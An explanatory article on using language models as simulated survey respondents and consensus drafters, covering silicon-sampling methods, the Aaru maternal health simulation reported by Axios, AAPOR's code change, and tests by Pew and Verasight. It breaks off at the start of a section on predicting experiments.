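# Language models as substitutes for public input: simulated survey respondents and machine-written consensus statements

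## What public input is for, and where language models now stand in for it

Public input is what people tell a government, company or other organization before it decides something that affects them. They may answer a poll, respond to a consultation, or spend several weekends in a citizens' assembly. In the 2020s, researchers and companies began using large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, for parts of this work.

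Language models stand in for public input in two ways. In silicon sampling, a model answers survey questions as if it were many different people, and the researcher treats the answers as survey data. In the other technique, real people write down their opinions and the model drafts a group statement, a short text meant to express what they can jointly endorse. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Both techniques raise the question of what information comes from living people and what the model fills in.

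### Surveys, assemblies and consultations

A probability survey draws participants at random from a frame, a list that covers as much of the population as possible, so that everyone on the list has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) gives this definition in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026). The Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, draws home addresses at random and writes to them by post. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, explains in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) that nobody can volunteer. Opt-in surveys take people who sign up, often for a small payment. They cost less, but one person with a few fake accounts can fill in hundreds a day.

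Random selection lets pollsters calculate how far luck alone could have thrown the result off. If a share $p$ of the population holds a view and $n$ people answer, then about 95 samples in 100 will land within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the true share. Axios (2026), in *Thursday's health stories*, reported a health poll by the company Ipsos with 1,225 respondents. Setting $p$ at 0.5, the worst case, gives 2.8 percentage points; the published margin was 2.9, and weighting usually widens the margin a little. To halve it, Ipsos would have needed about 4,900 people.

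Weighting adjusts for some groups replying more than others. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of those who replied, each young respondent counts twice and each older one counts 0.89 times. This corrects the proportions but assumes that the young people who replied think like the ones who didn't, which nobody can check from the survey alone. Kennedy concedes that some recent election polls with good random samples were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. Ordinary polling therefore involves modelling too, as sellers of simulations like to point out. But weighting only changes how much each person's answer counts and doesn't create new answers.

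A citizens' assembly also recruits by lottery, usually balancing the draw by age, sex and region, but it involves far fewer people and requires much more of them. A few dozen to a hundred or so members hear experts and campaigners, question them, argue in small groups and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018, with 99 citizens and a chair, considered the country's abortion law ahead of the 2018 referendum. Members may well change their minds, and the process is meant to allow this. The results give some idea of what people might think after studying an issue, rather than what they think when a poll reaches them.

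In a consultation, an authority publishes a proposal and anyone may respond. Respondents are not drawn by lottery, so people with strong feelings or a direct stake are overrepresented, and the count of replies for and against is a poor guide to national opinion.

### Measurement, knowledge and authority

Suppose a health minister wants to reform maternity care. She may want to measure what share of adults would support paid leave. She may also lack knowledge that members of the public have. Perhaps the labour ward in one town shut last year, and the first bus to the new clinic arrives after the morning appointments have ended. The ministry's staff won't ask about the bus in a questionnaire, because none of them know about it. Finally, she may need authority for her decision. If people who dislike the reform, or others like them, have had a say, they have a reason to accept it.

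Surveys are best at measurement, but their fixed answer options capture little that their designers did not foresee. Consultations measure opinion badly but can bring in such knowledge, so one reply about a bus can be more useful than a thousand form letters. An assembly of 100 people would have a sampling margin of nearly ten points even if its members never deliberated, so estimating a percentage is not a good reason to convene one. Its claim to authority rests on the selection of its members by lottery and the work they visibly put in.

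Polls also carry some authority. Kennedy describes them as a way for leaders to learn what hardships people face and what they want done. Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth, told Mother Jones magazine that public opinion is "a core component of democratic accountability".

These distinctions matter for any substitute. A program that forecast every poll result exactly would provide the measurement at almost no cost, but the minister would still not know about the bus, and the people affected would still not have had their say.

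### What a language model brings to a survey question

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next. After "The capital of France is", it gives nearly all the probability to "Paris". After a survey question with lettered options, it divides the probability among the letters. A researcher can record these probabilities or have the program draw one answer at random according to them. The probabilities shift when the question is preceded by a backstory, which is a description of a person by age, sex, political party and so on.

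The probabilities come from training, in which a developer adjusts the program on an enormous body of text until it predicts that text well. The model prior is what the trained model predicts about people's answers before it receives any new information from them. The training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), written for the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Because the debate took place after the cutoff, the manager can paste in a transcript, but the model can still only predict how voters reacted.

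The cutoff also complicates testing. A model that reproduces the result of an old election may simply have met the result in training, as Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) points out. (Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point stands.)

After the first stage, the developer uses feedback training to adjust the model towards answers that human or machine raters prefer. This makes the assistant more agreeable but may make its answers less representative of the public. The journalist Alys Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, recounts a study led by Shibani Santurkar in which such training moved models' opinions closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans.

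### Three degrees of substitution

In replacement, the most complete form of substitution, the model supplies every answer to the question at hand. People have contributed only earlier and indirectly, by writing the text the model was trained on and by answering the censuses and old surveys used to build the simulated respondents' backstories.

A model can also supplement a smaller human sample. The result depends on how the human and simulated responses are combined, and it is easy to combine them badly. *AI polls are fake polls* (2026), published on the statistician Nate Silver's site Silver Bulletin, reports that a firm called the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents, so nearly a quarter of its sample was simulated. Even a co-founder of Electric Twin, which sells simulated audiences, would not defend that. Some statistical methods use the human answers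 to correct the model's errors, and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that these methods can increase the power of an existing survey.

When a language model mediates, as in the Habermas Machine, participants write their own opinions and judge the statements the model drafts from them. The opinions are newly collected, so the question is how much of them the drafts preserve. AI interviewers, which several firms now use to question real respondents by voice or text, replace the staff who ask the questions, while people still give all the answers.

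The AAPOR task-force report *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) treats simulated answers as one of the riskier uses of AI in the field. It describes problems of validity and disclosure as particularly serious when people use such answers for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory checks.

### The case for simulation

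Supporters of simulated respondents begin their case with the problems of polling, which their critics also acknowledge. The University of Michigan's alumni association noted in *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) that polls have become far more expensive because fewer people respond. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt who opposes simulated respondents, told Mother Jones that accurate polling gets harder and more expensive every year. Cheap online surveys can be contaminated by nonhuman responses, which Westwood found made up at least 4% of the total in an experiment on one major platform.

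Simulated respondents are an attractive alternative. "We are significantly faster and cheaper than traditional polling, and still more accurate," Cameron Fink has said of Aaru, the New York simulation company he co-founded. Silver Bulletin's writer agrees that it is faster and cheaper but disputes that it is more accurate. Jon Nash, co-founder of the research company Prime Radiant, told Key that the model behind his simulated voters can take in new data daily and suggest topics to canvassers street by street. Simulation also helps keep plans secret. Businesses already test ideas on simulated audiences when they fear a leak, and Key can see why a government preparing a budget might do the same.

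Anyone can type any profile into a model, which is also an argument for simulating people who are hard to reach. Silver's comment on the article raises an objection that seems right and considerably weakens this argument. Silver grants that a model might reasonably estimate what a young Black man who voted for Trump would say, but if opinion among such voters shifted, the estimate would miss it. Groups that pollsters rarely reach have also left fewer survey answers on which to base a simulation.

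Not all sellers of simulated respondents claim to replace polls. Ben Warner, co-founder of Electric Twin, compares simulation and polling to different tools in one box, and says he would probably still expect asking people to be more accurate for voting intention. Members of a Harvard political science panel predicted a larger role for simulation in 2024. They wrote that humans now fill out surveys and computers fill the gaps, and that in future these roles would be reversed.

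### Who uses it

Adoption is hard to measure because much of the evidence comes from companies with products to sell. It is most established in market research. Aaru has reached a $1 billion valuation, and most of the clients it mentions are businesses such as EY and McDonald's. Qualtrics, a widely used online survey platform, offers simulated respondents, and Ipsos is developing a synthetic panel. *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports that Gallup and Stanford University have partnered with companies of this kind.

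The extent of use in politics is less clear. Aaru advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". In May 2026 Prime Radiant was preparing tools for a coming mayoral election in Britain, and Key notes a *Spectator* report from the year before that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff in Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. The Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that any American campaigns using the method were "keeping it incredibly quiet". Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* (2026) cites a trade survey that found 83% of political consultants regularly using AI, but that covers everything from writing code to sorting voter data.

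Some researchers have begun to draw up rules for how political parties use simulated focus groups. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Claudio Novelli of Yale told Karpas (2026) that under his team's rules, parties may use them for internal brainstorming but should not rely on them to learn how voters make sense of politics or to decide whether to enter an alliance.

Leif Weatherby and Benjamin Recht wrote in April that silicon sampling was "suddenly everywhere", but a month later Rothschild and colleagues called AI data collection of any kind "still relatively uncommon". The second description is probably more accurate for published opinion polls. In tests from the autumn of 2026, both Verasight and a Pew study, *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), found simulated answers a poor replacement for real ones, which gave pollsters little reason to adopt the method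 quickly.

### The Axios article of March 2026

A news story prompted *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good* (Weatherby and Recht, 2026). On 19 March 2026 the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton: States must lead on maternal health crisis* (2026), an interview with the founder of a maternal health centre at Heartland Forward, a policy organisation in Arkansas. The article cited new findings by Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. At first it did not mention that Aaru had simulated these people. Axios then added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm" and recorded the change in an editor's note. In the revised sentence, the findings still "show" what "a majority of people" trust.

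Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reports that 52.6% of its simulated respondents trust physicians and 52.1% trust nurses. If 1,225 randomly chosen adults had given those answers, the margin of error of 2.8 points would have left open whether a majority trusted either group. The margin has no meaning for a simulation, because Aaru could shrink it to 0.3 points by running 100,000 simulated respondents without reducing any error in the model prior. The document nevertheless presents the method as free of "bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects", although simulation removes only the last two.

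Heartland Forward disclosed the method in its press release of the same day, *Heartland Forward Calls It a National Priority* (2026), but described it as a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a hurried reader could easily take for a poll. The release also states that nearly 60% of Americans report direct or secondhand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth, though simulated respondents have no such experience. Under the heading "A Clear National Mandate", it claims authority from the public, although nobody had asked the public.

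AAPOR's members amended their code in June 2026. Under the new text, respondents are human beings, and researchers should not call AI-created data a "poll" or "survey". A study that mixes human and AI-created data must make clear that not all its participants were human. The code binds only AAPOR's members, so it does not cover many of the companies and newsrooms involved.

In July, Heartland Forward's maternal health project commissioned another study from the consultancy of Kellyanne Conway, a former adviser to Donald Trump. *Poll: Americans find common ground on moms and babies* (Axios, 2026) reported that 77% of voters thought maternal health in America needed to improve. The questions differed from those in Aaru's simulation, so the result neither confirms nor refutes it. Axios stated at the end of the article that the poll questioned 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 16 July.

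## How a simulated survey respondent is made

Much of the research on silicon sampling follows a procedure that Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters.

### From a backstory to a percentage

The operator first needs a set of backstories that matches the population's makeup. Argyle and colleagues turned each real ANES respondent's recorded answers into a few first-person sentences. One backstory describes a 26-year-old white man from Arkansas who is slightly conservative and a weak Republican, does not attend church, and is very interested in politics. The text ends with "In the 2016 presidential election, I voted for", and the model supplies the next word.

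The researchers added up GPT-3's probabilities for "Trump", "Donald", "TRUMP" and similar variants, did the same for Clinton, and rescaled the two totals to sum to 100%. If the Trump variants had 60% of the raw probability and the Clinton variants 18%, rescaling would give 77% and 23%, the split GPT-3 produced for the man from Arkansas.

The last step is to average over all the backstories:

$$\text{simulated share of answer } v=\sum_b w_b\,p(v\mid b)$$

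Here $w_b$ is the share of the population that fits backstory $b$, and $p(v\mid b)$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $v$ after reading that backstory. The weights $w_b$ come from people's answers to a census or survey about their age, race or party, while the probabilities $p(v\mid b)$ come from the model prior.

Some kinds of people write far more online than others, so a model without a backstory gives answers that reflect an unknown mixture of them. Weighting by known population shares corrects the mixture but not any error in $p(v\mid b)$, and Argyle and colleagues say that the method depends on the model getting those probabilities right.

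Operators can also get the weights wrong. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, drew each trait separately from the ANES, so party, age and ideology were not correlated as they are in real people. If 35% of a population were Republicans and 35% were liberals, separate draws would make 12% of the sample liberal Republicans. Chapala and colleagues accept that some of their profiles are implausible, but cite an earlier study by Sun and colleagues in which separate draws matched the ANES totals better than real combinations of traits did. This odd result suggests that matching the totals is weak evidence that the simulated people are right.

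Suppose one group makes up 60% of a population and another makes up 40%. The model predicts that 30% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group approve of a policy, while the true figures are 45% and 65%.

$$\text{simulated: } 0.6\times 0.30+0.4\times 0.80=0.50$$

$$\text{true: } 0.6\times 0.45+0.4\times 0.65=0.53$$

The total is off by 3 points, about as much as chance alone could produce in an ordinary poll, but the figure for each group is off by 15 points. The model has also widened the disagreement between the groups from 20 points to 50. An operator who reused these simulated groups for a town where the larger group makes up 90% of residents would report 35% approval when the true figure was 47%.

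A simulation may get the percentage right on every question without containing anyone who answers like the real respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko proposed a measure of this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026). For each human respondent, they find the simulated respondent with the most similar answers, then compare the distance between the two with the distances between humans. On two US surveys, none of the models they tested matched the human respondents as closely as other humans did. Under the main settings, all of the models did worse than a crude baseline that draws each answer independently from the human percentages, ignoring how opinions go together. The baseline had the advantage of using the true percentages. When the researchers corrected the models' percentages too, the models beat the baseline but still did worse than a statistical model fitted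 to the human data.

### Algorithmic fidelity and the three GPT-3 studies

The probabilities must have a property that Argyle and colleagues call algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in the matching human groups. Their idea is that a language model has many biases rather than one, and that a backstory selects among them. They do not claim that a model can simulate a particular individual.

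They proposed four criteria:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can infer from an answer key facts about the person in the backstory ("backward continuity").
3. The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to each other as they are in human data ("pattern correspondence").

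The paper sets no numerical thresholds but calls for repeated support across many groups and data sources. A well-written character in a novel could meet the first three criteria. Pattern correspondence is the most useful to a pollster because it is the only one that requires a comparison with a population's actual answers.

The first study used an existing survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. GPT-3 wrote lists for 2,107 backstories matching the human participants, for $29 in fees. The researchers then hired 2,873 people to judge the lists without knowing their source. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.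 GPT-3's lists therefore reflected the partisanship in the backstories, but less clearly than the human lists reflected their writers' partisanship. This is a lenient Turing test, because such short lists give a judge very little evidence.

The second study predicted presidential votes, using up to ten facts about each ANES respondent.

| Election | Republican share, ANES respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched | Votes matched among pure independents |
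|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 election result. The model matched more individual votes in 2020 than in any other year tested, but its error in the vote total was also the largest, at 6 points, so accuracy on one measure is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

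The ten facts included party identification and ideology. Among strong partisans, GPT-3 matched 97% of votes in every election, but anyone who knows that a voter is a strong Republican can predict their vote nearly as well. Among independents who leaned to neither party, whose backstories reveal less about how they vote, it did little better than chance in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply, fairly, that these voters are hard for anyone to predict, but they are also the voters a campaign would most want to know about.

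The third study used twelve items from the 2016 ANES. The researchers gave GPT-3 a mock interview containing a real person's answers to all but one of the questions and had it fill in the missing answer. They repeated this for every question and every respondent, more than 50,000 times. They then measured how strongly each pair of items was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. On average, the values for GPT-3 differed from the human ones by 0.026. The match is close, but each GPT-3 value measured the association between simulated answers to one item and real answers to another, because GPT-3 supplied only one answer per interview.

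### Probabilities or sampled answers

Recorded probabilities, as in the voting study, and sampled answers should agree over many draws, unless the operator changes the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely words. At temperature $T$ the program replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Argyle and colleagues set $T$ to 0.7 when they sampled answers. At that setting, the 77% chance of a Trump vote from the man in Arkansas would become 85%. With $T$ close to zero, it would become 100%, and the simulation would leave out the 23% of similar men who voted for Clinton.

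*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how to get a survey answer from a language model. It compares eight methods on ten openly available models, using 32 million simulated answers to four American and German surveys of political attitudes. Reading the probability of the first word, a popular method since Argyle and colleagues used it, did worst overall. Forcing the model to pick one of the valid options worked best for predicting individuals' answers in most of the surveys. Having the model write out a percentage for each option gave the best results for groups.

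First-word probabilities also proved unstable. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and swapped names for letters, neither of which should change the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between the versions and 0 means chance, first-word probabilities from the larger models scored 0.27 and forced choices scored 0.74. A model may favour the label A regardless of which option it marks. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes an earlier study that compared 43 models with the American Community Survey and found such label bias, along with nearly random answers.

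On the 2016 ANES vote question, however, none of the alternatives matched the distribution within groups significantly better than first-word probabilities did, so these results do not overturn the original voting study. The large differences appeared in the German election surveys, which had nine or ten possible answers instead of three.

Ahnert and colleagues also let models reason in writing before answering, which did not consistently improve the match and sometimes made it worse. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the finding may not hold for the leading reasoning models of 2026.

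When a question allows several answers, the sampled responses can be so similar that no simulated respondent ever picks some of the options, according to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026). An operator who saw only these responses might conclude that nobody holds those views. Reading the probability of each option separately would at least show whether the model gives the unchosen options some probability.

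### One question at a time or the whole questionnaire

Most researchers start a fresh session for each question so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) calls this slow sampling and reports it in 66 of 75 preprints. Fast sampling puts the whole questionnaire into one prompt. It is cheaper and closer to the experience of human respondents, who remember earlier questions when they answer later ones.

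Lam and colleagues compared the two modes on the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave the model 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, job, religion and home language, and created 30 simulated versions of each person in each mode. The test covered 27 questions, eight on the effects of immigration and 19 on whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified. Fast sampling took 3 seconds per respondent, compared with 20 for the other mode, and cost half as much.

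Fast sampling was also about as accurate as slow sampling. Its averages missed the human ones by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for slow sampling. The abstract's description of fast sampling as "monotonically superior" is an overstatement, because it was clearly better on immigration but had a slightly larger average error on the ethical questions. Slow sampling also wasn't quite a test of asking one question at a time, because it put related questions in the same prompt, including all eight on immigration. The comparison therefore supports asking everything at once to save money, but it doesn't settle whether earlier answers influence later ones within a set of related questions.

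Both modes had a much larger fault, which was that their answers varied too little. The standard deviation of simulated answers was only 24% of the human figure with slow sampling and 23% with fast. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, real Singaporeans rated benefit fraud 2.51 on average and differed considerably, while almost all the simulated ones answered 1. The simulated respondents were almost as unanimous that immigrants fill important jobs, a question that divided real people. The main exception was homosexuality, on which simulated answers varied about two-thirds as much as human ones.

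Both modes erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions. Changing how the questions were asked did not remove most of the error, which suggests that the error came mainly from the model prior.

The simulation also reproduced associations between opinions less accurately. Lam and colleagues calculated Cramér's V for each pair of questions and checked whether the pairs with strong associations among humans also had them in the simulation. The correlation on immigration was 0.28 for slow sampling and 0.42 for fast; on ethics it was 0.57 and 0.69. Fresh samples of the human data scored almost exactly 1. These results are far worse than GPT-3's in the mock interviews. The design probably explains part of the gap, because in Singapore the model simulated both opinions in every pair and had no real answer to work from.

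### Demographic facts or political attitudes

The backstory's contents seem to matter more than its format. Argyle and colleagues removed elements from their 2016 backstories and found that party was the most useful, followed by ideology. No single element did as well as the full description, so GPT-3 was using several of them together. However, adding the person's home state or interest in politics made the predictions slightly worse.

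Chapala and colleagues ran a similar test with GPT-4.1-mini on ten ANES questions from 2020. They measured the distance between simulated and human answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Backstory | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| All eight traits | 0.090 |
| Without ideology | 0.098 |
| Without ideology or party | 0.186 |
| No backstory | 0.265 |

Removing ideology from the backstory made little difference while party remained, but removing both undid more than half of the improvement from the backstory. Race, age, gender and the remaining traits still moved the total closer to the human total. When Chapala and colleagues looked at one trait at a time, though, only ideology and party substantially reproduced the differences between real groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that attitudes such as these also had the strongest and most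 consistent effect on performance in a study of vote choice in the 2024 ANES by Sen and colleagues (2026).

A simulation saves less surveying when its backstories include attitudes. An operator can take age, sex and region from a census, but somebody has to ask people about their politics, and those answers go out of date. The closer the attitudes in the backstory are to the new question, the less the model has to fill in and the more the operator depends on an existing survey. Digital twins rely most on existing data, since each backstory is built from a single person's earlier answers or interview.

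### Who is speaking, and socially desirable answers

Argyle and colleagues wrote the prompts for their voting study in the first person ("I am a man"), while the Singapore prompts used the second person ("You are"). Ahnert and colleagues told the model that it was a political scientist predicting someone else's response. They also cite Lutz and colleagues (2025), who found that an interview format brought the simulated answers closer to human ones.

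The choice of person may affect how polite the answers are. Human respondents tend to give interviewers socially desirable answers, and language models do too, perhaps because feedback training discourages them from expressing prejudice. Chapala and colleagues measured the difference between how far simulated and human respondents leaned towards the desirable answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. All three of their models leaned further than people did, by 0.12 to 0.22 on average.

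Of the remedies they then borrowed from survey research, the most successful was to ask what "this respondent" would think instead of "what do you think". The average gap from the human answers, ignoring direction, fell from 0.198 to 0.155 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.314 to 0.250 for a small Llama model from Meta. For a larger Llama model the gap grew slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically reliable. Third-person wording is therefore worth trying, but an operator can't rely on it to narrow the gap.

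Reversing the question gave erratic results, partly because questions are hard to reverse. One ANES item is about a family in which the man has a job and the woman looks after the home. The reversed version was about a couple who share both tasks, which is a different subject, and all three models did much worse on it.

A preamble promising that there were no correct answers and that nobody would judge the respondent backfired on GPT-4.1-mini, raising its gap from 0.198 to 0.263. An instruction to value logic and objectivity also raised the gap, to 0.240. Chapala and colleagues suggest that such instructions may draw attention to the idea of being judged, but they did not test this explanation.

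It is also unclear what the measure captures, because on every question that had a socially desirable answer, that answer was the more left-leaning one. The model's apparent tendency to give socially desirable answers may partly be its political lean, and rewording a question to reduce that tendency would not necessarily correct the lean.

### Choosing a set-up and tracing its errors

Even with only two options for each of the five choices, an operator would have 32 possible set-ups. Jamie Cummins warns in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) that such choices, most of them defensible in principle, can produce dramatically different estimates even for simple effects. A set-up that matched human answers in one study may not work in another. Operators can check which set-up comes closest if they have human answers to the same question, but then they have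 less need of a simulation. Without those answers, they may be tempted to pick the result that looks most plausible or pleases the client.

Survey methodologists sort the errors of an ordinary poll by where in the process they arise, and it would help to do the same for simulations. Some errors concern who answers, because the list of the population is incomplete, chance affects the draw, or people refuse. Others concern the answers themselves, because a question measures the wrong thing or somebody processes the replies badly. Sen and colleagues adapted this scheme to simulations as TS2E, which, according to *Answering the persona, not the person*, assigns errors to stages of the design. In the weighting formula, a mistake about who makes up the population affects $w_b$. A poor backstory, a leading question, a clumsy way of extracting the answer and the model prior all affect $p(v\mid b)$.

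Researchers have not settled on one classification. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) identifies seven sources of bias, while *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* divides a simulation into layers so that operators can look for faults in each. Applying any of these schemes requires a full account of the set-up, but Ahnert and colleagues note that published studies often give too little detail about how they got answers from the model.

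## How well simulated polls match real ones

A simulated poll can match a real one on the overall percentages and still get other things wrong, such as the differences between groups, the spread of opinion within a group, or the combinations of answers that individuals give. Most published tests examine only one or two of these. Together, they suggest that overall percentages are the easiest to reproduce and individuals' answers the hardest, although even the overall percentages are often quite inaccurate.

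### Pew's simulated panel

Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a standing group of randomly selected adults who answer its surveys. For three of these surveys in 2026, Pew built a digital twin of each panellist it included: 6,700 for the January survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions as each twin.

The backstories were unusually detailed. Besides age, race, income, county, religious attendance and recent votes, they drew on 71 items from a Pew survey of political attitudes that the same person had taken in 2025. These covered subjects such as trust in other people, transgender athletes and Social Security. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added notes on each person. The twins answered the questions one at a time, in the same order and language as their human counterparts, and the prompt included the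 answers already given. Pew used the January survey to choose between set-ups, which if anything should have made the simulation look more accurate on that survey.

Smith and colleagues report that the simulated percentages differed from the real ones by an average of 12 points across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. For a random sample of 6,700 people, sampling error would usually be no more than 1.2 points, or slightly more after weighting.

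A simulation can get the general direction of opinion right and still have a large average error across the answer options. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports the January results on abortion. Among real adults, 60% thought it should be legal in all or most cases, and the simulation put the figure at 62%. But the simulation had 13% choosing "legal in all cases", compared with 23% of real adults, and nobody choosing "illegal in all cases", compared with 11%. The average gap across the four options was 10.5 points. The simulation would have served a newspaper that wanted only the headline figure, but not a party trying to count the firmest opponents of abortion.

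Pew also acknowledges that models are generally more accurate when asked directly for a group's percentages. It simulated individuals to see where the errors arose. The 12-point figure therefore applies to polls of simulated respondents and may overstate the error of a model that estimates the percentages directly.

Many of the errors arose because simulated respondents agreed with each other too often. Pew Research Center found that 98% of simulated Americans thought China gains more than the United States from trade between them. Only 42% of real respondents thought so; 24% said both countries gain equally, 10% said the United States gains more and 19% weren't sure. Every simulated respondent said China had been getting stronger, compared with 62% of real ones. On 47% of the questions, at least one answer option got no simulated responses, which never happened in the human surveys.

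The simulation also underestimated how many people have less common experiences in their own lives. Only 1% of simulated Americans had visited ten or more foreign countries, compared with 13% in the real survey. One in five real adults had trouble falling asleep every day or most days, but only 1% of simulated adults did. A health department relying on the simulation would have concluded that serious insomnia is very rare.

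Simulated respondents also expressed less uncertainty than real people and answered more factual questions correctly. On opinion questions with a "not sure" option, real people chose it 16% of the time and simulated people 4%, although Pew Research Center had told the model that it was realistic not to know about some topics. On 13 factual questions, real people were right about half the time and simulated people about 80% of the time. For example, 52% of real adults correctly identified freedom of the press as a First Amendment right, compared with 98% of simulated adults.

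Simulated respondents that did not give the correct answer almost always chose "not sure" rather than a wrong option. The simulation therefore showed almost no false beliefs, so an official could not use it to learn which misconceptions to correct.

Pew also ran the January simulation with GPT-5.1 instead of Opus. The average error was 13.3 points, not much worse than Opus's 11.4 on the same survey, but the two models simulated very different publics.

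| January 2026 | Real respondents | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| See clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Republicans who say their members of Congress need not back Trump's policies when they disagree | 61% | 81% | 27% |

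Across the survey, GPT-5.1 tended to give answers at the ends of a scale ("extremely", "not at all"), while Opus tended towards the middle ("somewhat"). A strategist using Opus would have found that moderate Republicans had mixed feelings, while one using GPT-5.1 would have found them fervent. Pew found no topic on which either model was reliably better, so someone running a simulated poll could not choose between them by subject.

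Averaging the two wouldn't reliably help either. The average would put strong approval among Trump voters at 67%, close to the real 65%. But it would put dissatisfaction with the country at 85%, while Opus's own figure was almost exactly right.

### Forecasts of the 2026 midterm elections

Pew could only compare its simulation with another survey, which has errors of its own. An election result provides an outside check, and if the forecast is made before the election, the result cannot be in the model's training data.

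Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, used simulated voters to forecast 14 competitive Senate races in 2026. For each state, it drew 1,000 profiles from a table of 21 million types of voter, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on how many people identify with each party. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each simulated voter was to choose each candidate. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

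Its measure of error was the root-mean-square error of the margin between the two parties:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{14}\sum_{r=1}^{14}(\hat m_r-m_r)^2}$$

Here $\hat m_r$ is the forecast margin in race $r$ and $m_r$ is the actual margin. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The simulation's error was 8.3 points, and the polling averages' error was 6.4. These errors look large partly because a voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. An error of 8.3 points on the margin is about 4 points on each candidate's share.

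Both methods overestimated the Republicans, the simulation by 5.7 points on average and the polls by 3.8. Without this bias, the errors would be about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls 10.

The polls did better, but 14 races is a small sample, and Verasight scored both methods on preliminary returns. The simulation came respectably close for a method that interviewed nobody about these races, but it relied heavily on real people, whose 2024 votes and answers to Pew determined the mix of simulated voters in each state. As Verasight points out, elections are also about as easy as subjects get for this method. Most voters stick with their party, and each simulated voter's backstory includes a party.

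An academic study from the same election season erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated one week of polling for the House of Representatives. They gave their simulated voters biographies and memories of major events, showed some of them news, and took them through several stages of reasoning before they answered. Compared with using only demographic backstories, this moved the result towards the Democrats, the direction the real polls suggested. But the simulation gave the Democrats a lead of 18.7 points, while their lead in the polling average was 8.7.

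The comparison is with polls, not the election result, and the polls may have been wrong. Even if they had underestimated Democratic support by as much as Verasight found for the Senate polls, the simulation would still have overestimated it by about 6 points. One simulation leaned too far right and the other apparently too far left, so an operator cannot correct the results by subtracting a standard lean.

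### Predicting the results of experiments

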